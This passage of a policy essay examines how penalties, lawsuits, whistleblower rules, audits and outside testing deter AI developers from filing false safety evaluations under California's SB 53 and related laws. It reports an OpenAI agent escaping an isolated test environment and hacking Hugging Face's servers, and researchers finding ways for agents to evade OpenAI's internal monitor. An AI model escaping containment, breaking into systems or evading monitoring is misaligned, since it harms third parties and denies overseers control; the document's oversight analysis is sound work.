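| $30m (New York's original limit) | $22.5m | $6m | 4 hours |
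| $2bn (EU) | $1.5bn | $0.4bn | 11 days |

The EU figure is the maximum fine, and it assumes a developer with annual revenue of $68bn, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The Commission would have to show at least negligence to impose any fine.

Revenue overstates what a company could gain from a lie, because the gain is only what remains after the cost of serving the extra customers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the same quarter. Still, even a small advantage from a false report could be worth more than $1m. If understating a weapons score let a company of Anthropic's size release a model one day sooner, and the model raised its revenue by 5%, the extra day would bring in about $9m in revenue.

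The state limits apply per violation, and the laws don't define how many violations one false score makes, for example when a developer repeats it in its transparency report, a later update and a statement to the press. If 27% of reports are re-tested, deterring a lie worth $10m takes a penalty of $50m. That would require 50 violations in California and 18 in New York, where the limit rises after the first violation. A court might find that many violations in a long campaign of false statements, but it seems very unlikely to do so for a single false score.

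### The first accusation under SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by omitting results, not by reporting false ones. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them.

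OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older rules, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older rules include no assessment of loss of control.

The published documents leave out the tiers, which anyone can check. Only a court can decide whether that breaks the law, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If a court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI would owe at most $3m if each release counted as one violation, or at most $12m if each missing tier did.

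The case also points to a weakness in letting developers write their own rules. A company that promises detailed results has more ways to break its framework than one that promises little, so a $1m penalty for failing to follow a framework gives companies some reason to write vaguer ones.

### Lawsuits that are not limited to $1m

A false safety claim can break laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is not in dispute, because OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegations, still unproven, that the company misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate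 safeguards.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one for breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. This is close to a false evaluation report, although the disputed statement concerns how OpenAI ran its tests rather than a score.

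According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

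The investigation before the lawsuit suggests that a developer's account can be hard to check. In the press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), Bonta's office said it was asking the company more questions about cybersecurity incidents and monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint later accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on that accusation. But if a large company can give incomplete answers to a subpoena, a regulator that relies on documents may wait a long time for the ones it needs.

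The Associated Press reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT. The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. These suits are about how the product behaves, so they would become relevant to false reports mainly if they uncovered test results that contradict what the company told the public.

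Small penalties under consumer-protection law can add up when they apply to each violation. Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the penalty for misleading 5,000 customers could reach $50m. Florida also seeks repayment of profits, and later asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

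Such cases can end in large settlements. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had deliberately designed its apps to addict children, according to Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids* (2026). That is 18,000 times the limit in SB 53. A one-in-1,800 chance of losing that much would be enough to deter a risk-neutral company from a lie worth $10m to it. But the case concerned harm to millions of children, and it took about three years to settle. A misleading score on a weapons test might have no victims for a state to point to.

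Federal law also bars deceptive claims about products. Under securities law, investors may be able to sue a company that raised money with a false score if the score was important to their decision. These lawsuits become more likely as AI developers sell shares to the public, and the losses that investors claim can be far greater than any state fine.

### What else a developer has to lose

A developer considering a lie will count lost customers as well as fines. With 27% of reports re-tested, the total loss from being caught has to reach $50m to deter a lie worth $10m to the developer. If California's penalty accounts for $1m of that, the other $49m is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. A company whose business customers have to trust it with their data could easily lose more than that in a scandal. On this view, the legal penalty hardly needs to deter anyone by itself, and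 its main use is to establish officially that a statement was false.

The argument is persuasive for scores that outsiders often check, but weaker for private tests of dangerous abilities. If someone re-tests only one report in a hundred, the total loss has to reach $1.3bn, or about 8% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. Customers may also care less about a false weapons score than about a false coding score, because the model they bought works as well as before. A company that needs one good result to survive also has little reputation to protect.

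Employees can make it more likely that a false report is discovered, even without a re-test. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. In California, an employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

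These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. That probably includes an engineer who runs weapons tests, but may not include one who inflates a coding score or a marketing employee who chooses which figure to publish. The New York law has no whistleblower section. In California and Illinois, an employee who speaks up still risks a well-paid career and is offered no share of the penalty.

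Suppose five employees know about a lie and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If exposure would cost the company $50m in total, the average loss is about $20m, which is enough to deter a lie worth $10m to the company even if nobody re-tests the model. If exposure would bring only a $1m fine, the average loss is $0.4m, which is too little to deter it.

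Whistleblowers can also help expose concealment. If a developer secretly connects re-testers to a stronger model, the engineer who set it up knows. Each extra person the developer needs for the deception makes exposure more likely, and legal protection for those people makes it more likely still.

### Who checks developers now

Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the ban on false statements. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor could also re-run a test to check whether a published result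 was true, but the law doesn't require it.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's findings. But a developer that disliked one year's audit could still hire a different firm the next year, as factories in Gujarat could. The developer can also ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. It redacts both the report it publishes and the copies it gives to the state.

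A smaller provision in Illinois may help re-testers more. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about their models more easily. The law does not require these summaries to include the test settings, which could supply much of what outside testers now lack. All three states also require developers to keep redacted material for five years, but this applies to documents and not to the model that produced the results.

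Under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California will regulate AI auditors but won't require anyone to hire them. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must first register. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or use anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors can also apply for official recognition as independent verification organisations, and that an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability. This is similar to the scheme that Fathom proposed.

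Developers can still decline an audit for now, although one of the legislators behind California's new AI laws said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom has since brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year, and his order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. These verifiers could watch tests as they happen, which would make it much harder to swap the model.

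Federal checks on AI developers depend on the companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", as quoted by CBS News. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Because the accord is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors, the arrangement is closer to a review of procedures than to a re-test, and a company that falls short risks mainly embarrassment.

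### What outside testers have found

A critical reader can find weaknesses in a developer's risk report without re-running its tests, as METR did in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

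METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whether or not Anthropic had good reasons for withholding the examples, anyone who read only the published report would have got too favourable an impression. This is a reason to be wary of the redactions that all three state laws allow. Anthropic decided what to share, but METR published its own conclusions, including unflattering ones.

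Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The researchers tested a safeguard and did not repeat a published evaluation, but they found information that was not in OpenAI's public documents.

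Government institutes come closest to re-testing dangerous abilities. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk. Because AISI used its own test, it checked OpenAI's conclusion and not a particular score OpenAI had reported. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

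The AISI result confirmed a report that was already as alarming as it could be, and developers have much less reason to exaggerate a danger than to hide one. Running the same kind of test on a model that its developer had rated just below a safety threshold would be a more demanding check. But when access is voluntary, developers would be most reluctant to grant it for such a model.

### Carnegie's case for "trust but verify"

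*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and publish their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

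Gathering evidence first is reasonable given how quickly the technology changes, but SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The state receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, hears from whistleblowers and can sue. The law doesn't give it the power to run a developer's model or send in a tester it has chosen.

Carnegie's call for stronger evaluation could fill that gap if it led to a right of access like the one in the EU's AI Act. California would then need to pay testers and announce how many results they would check. It would also need to raise its limit on fines, unless lawsuits or lost customers added enough to the penalty.
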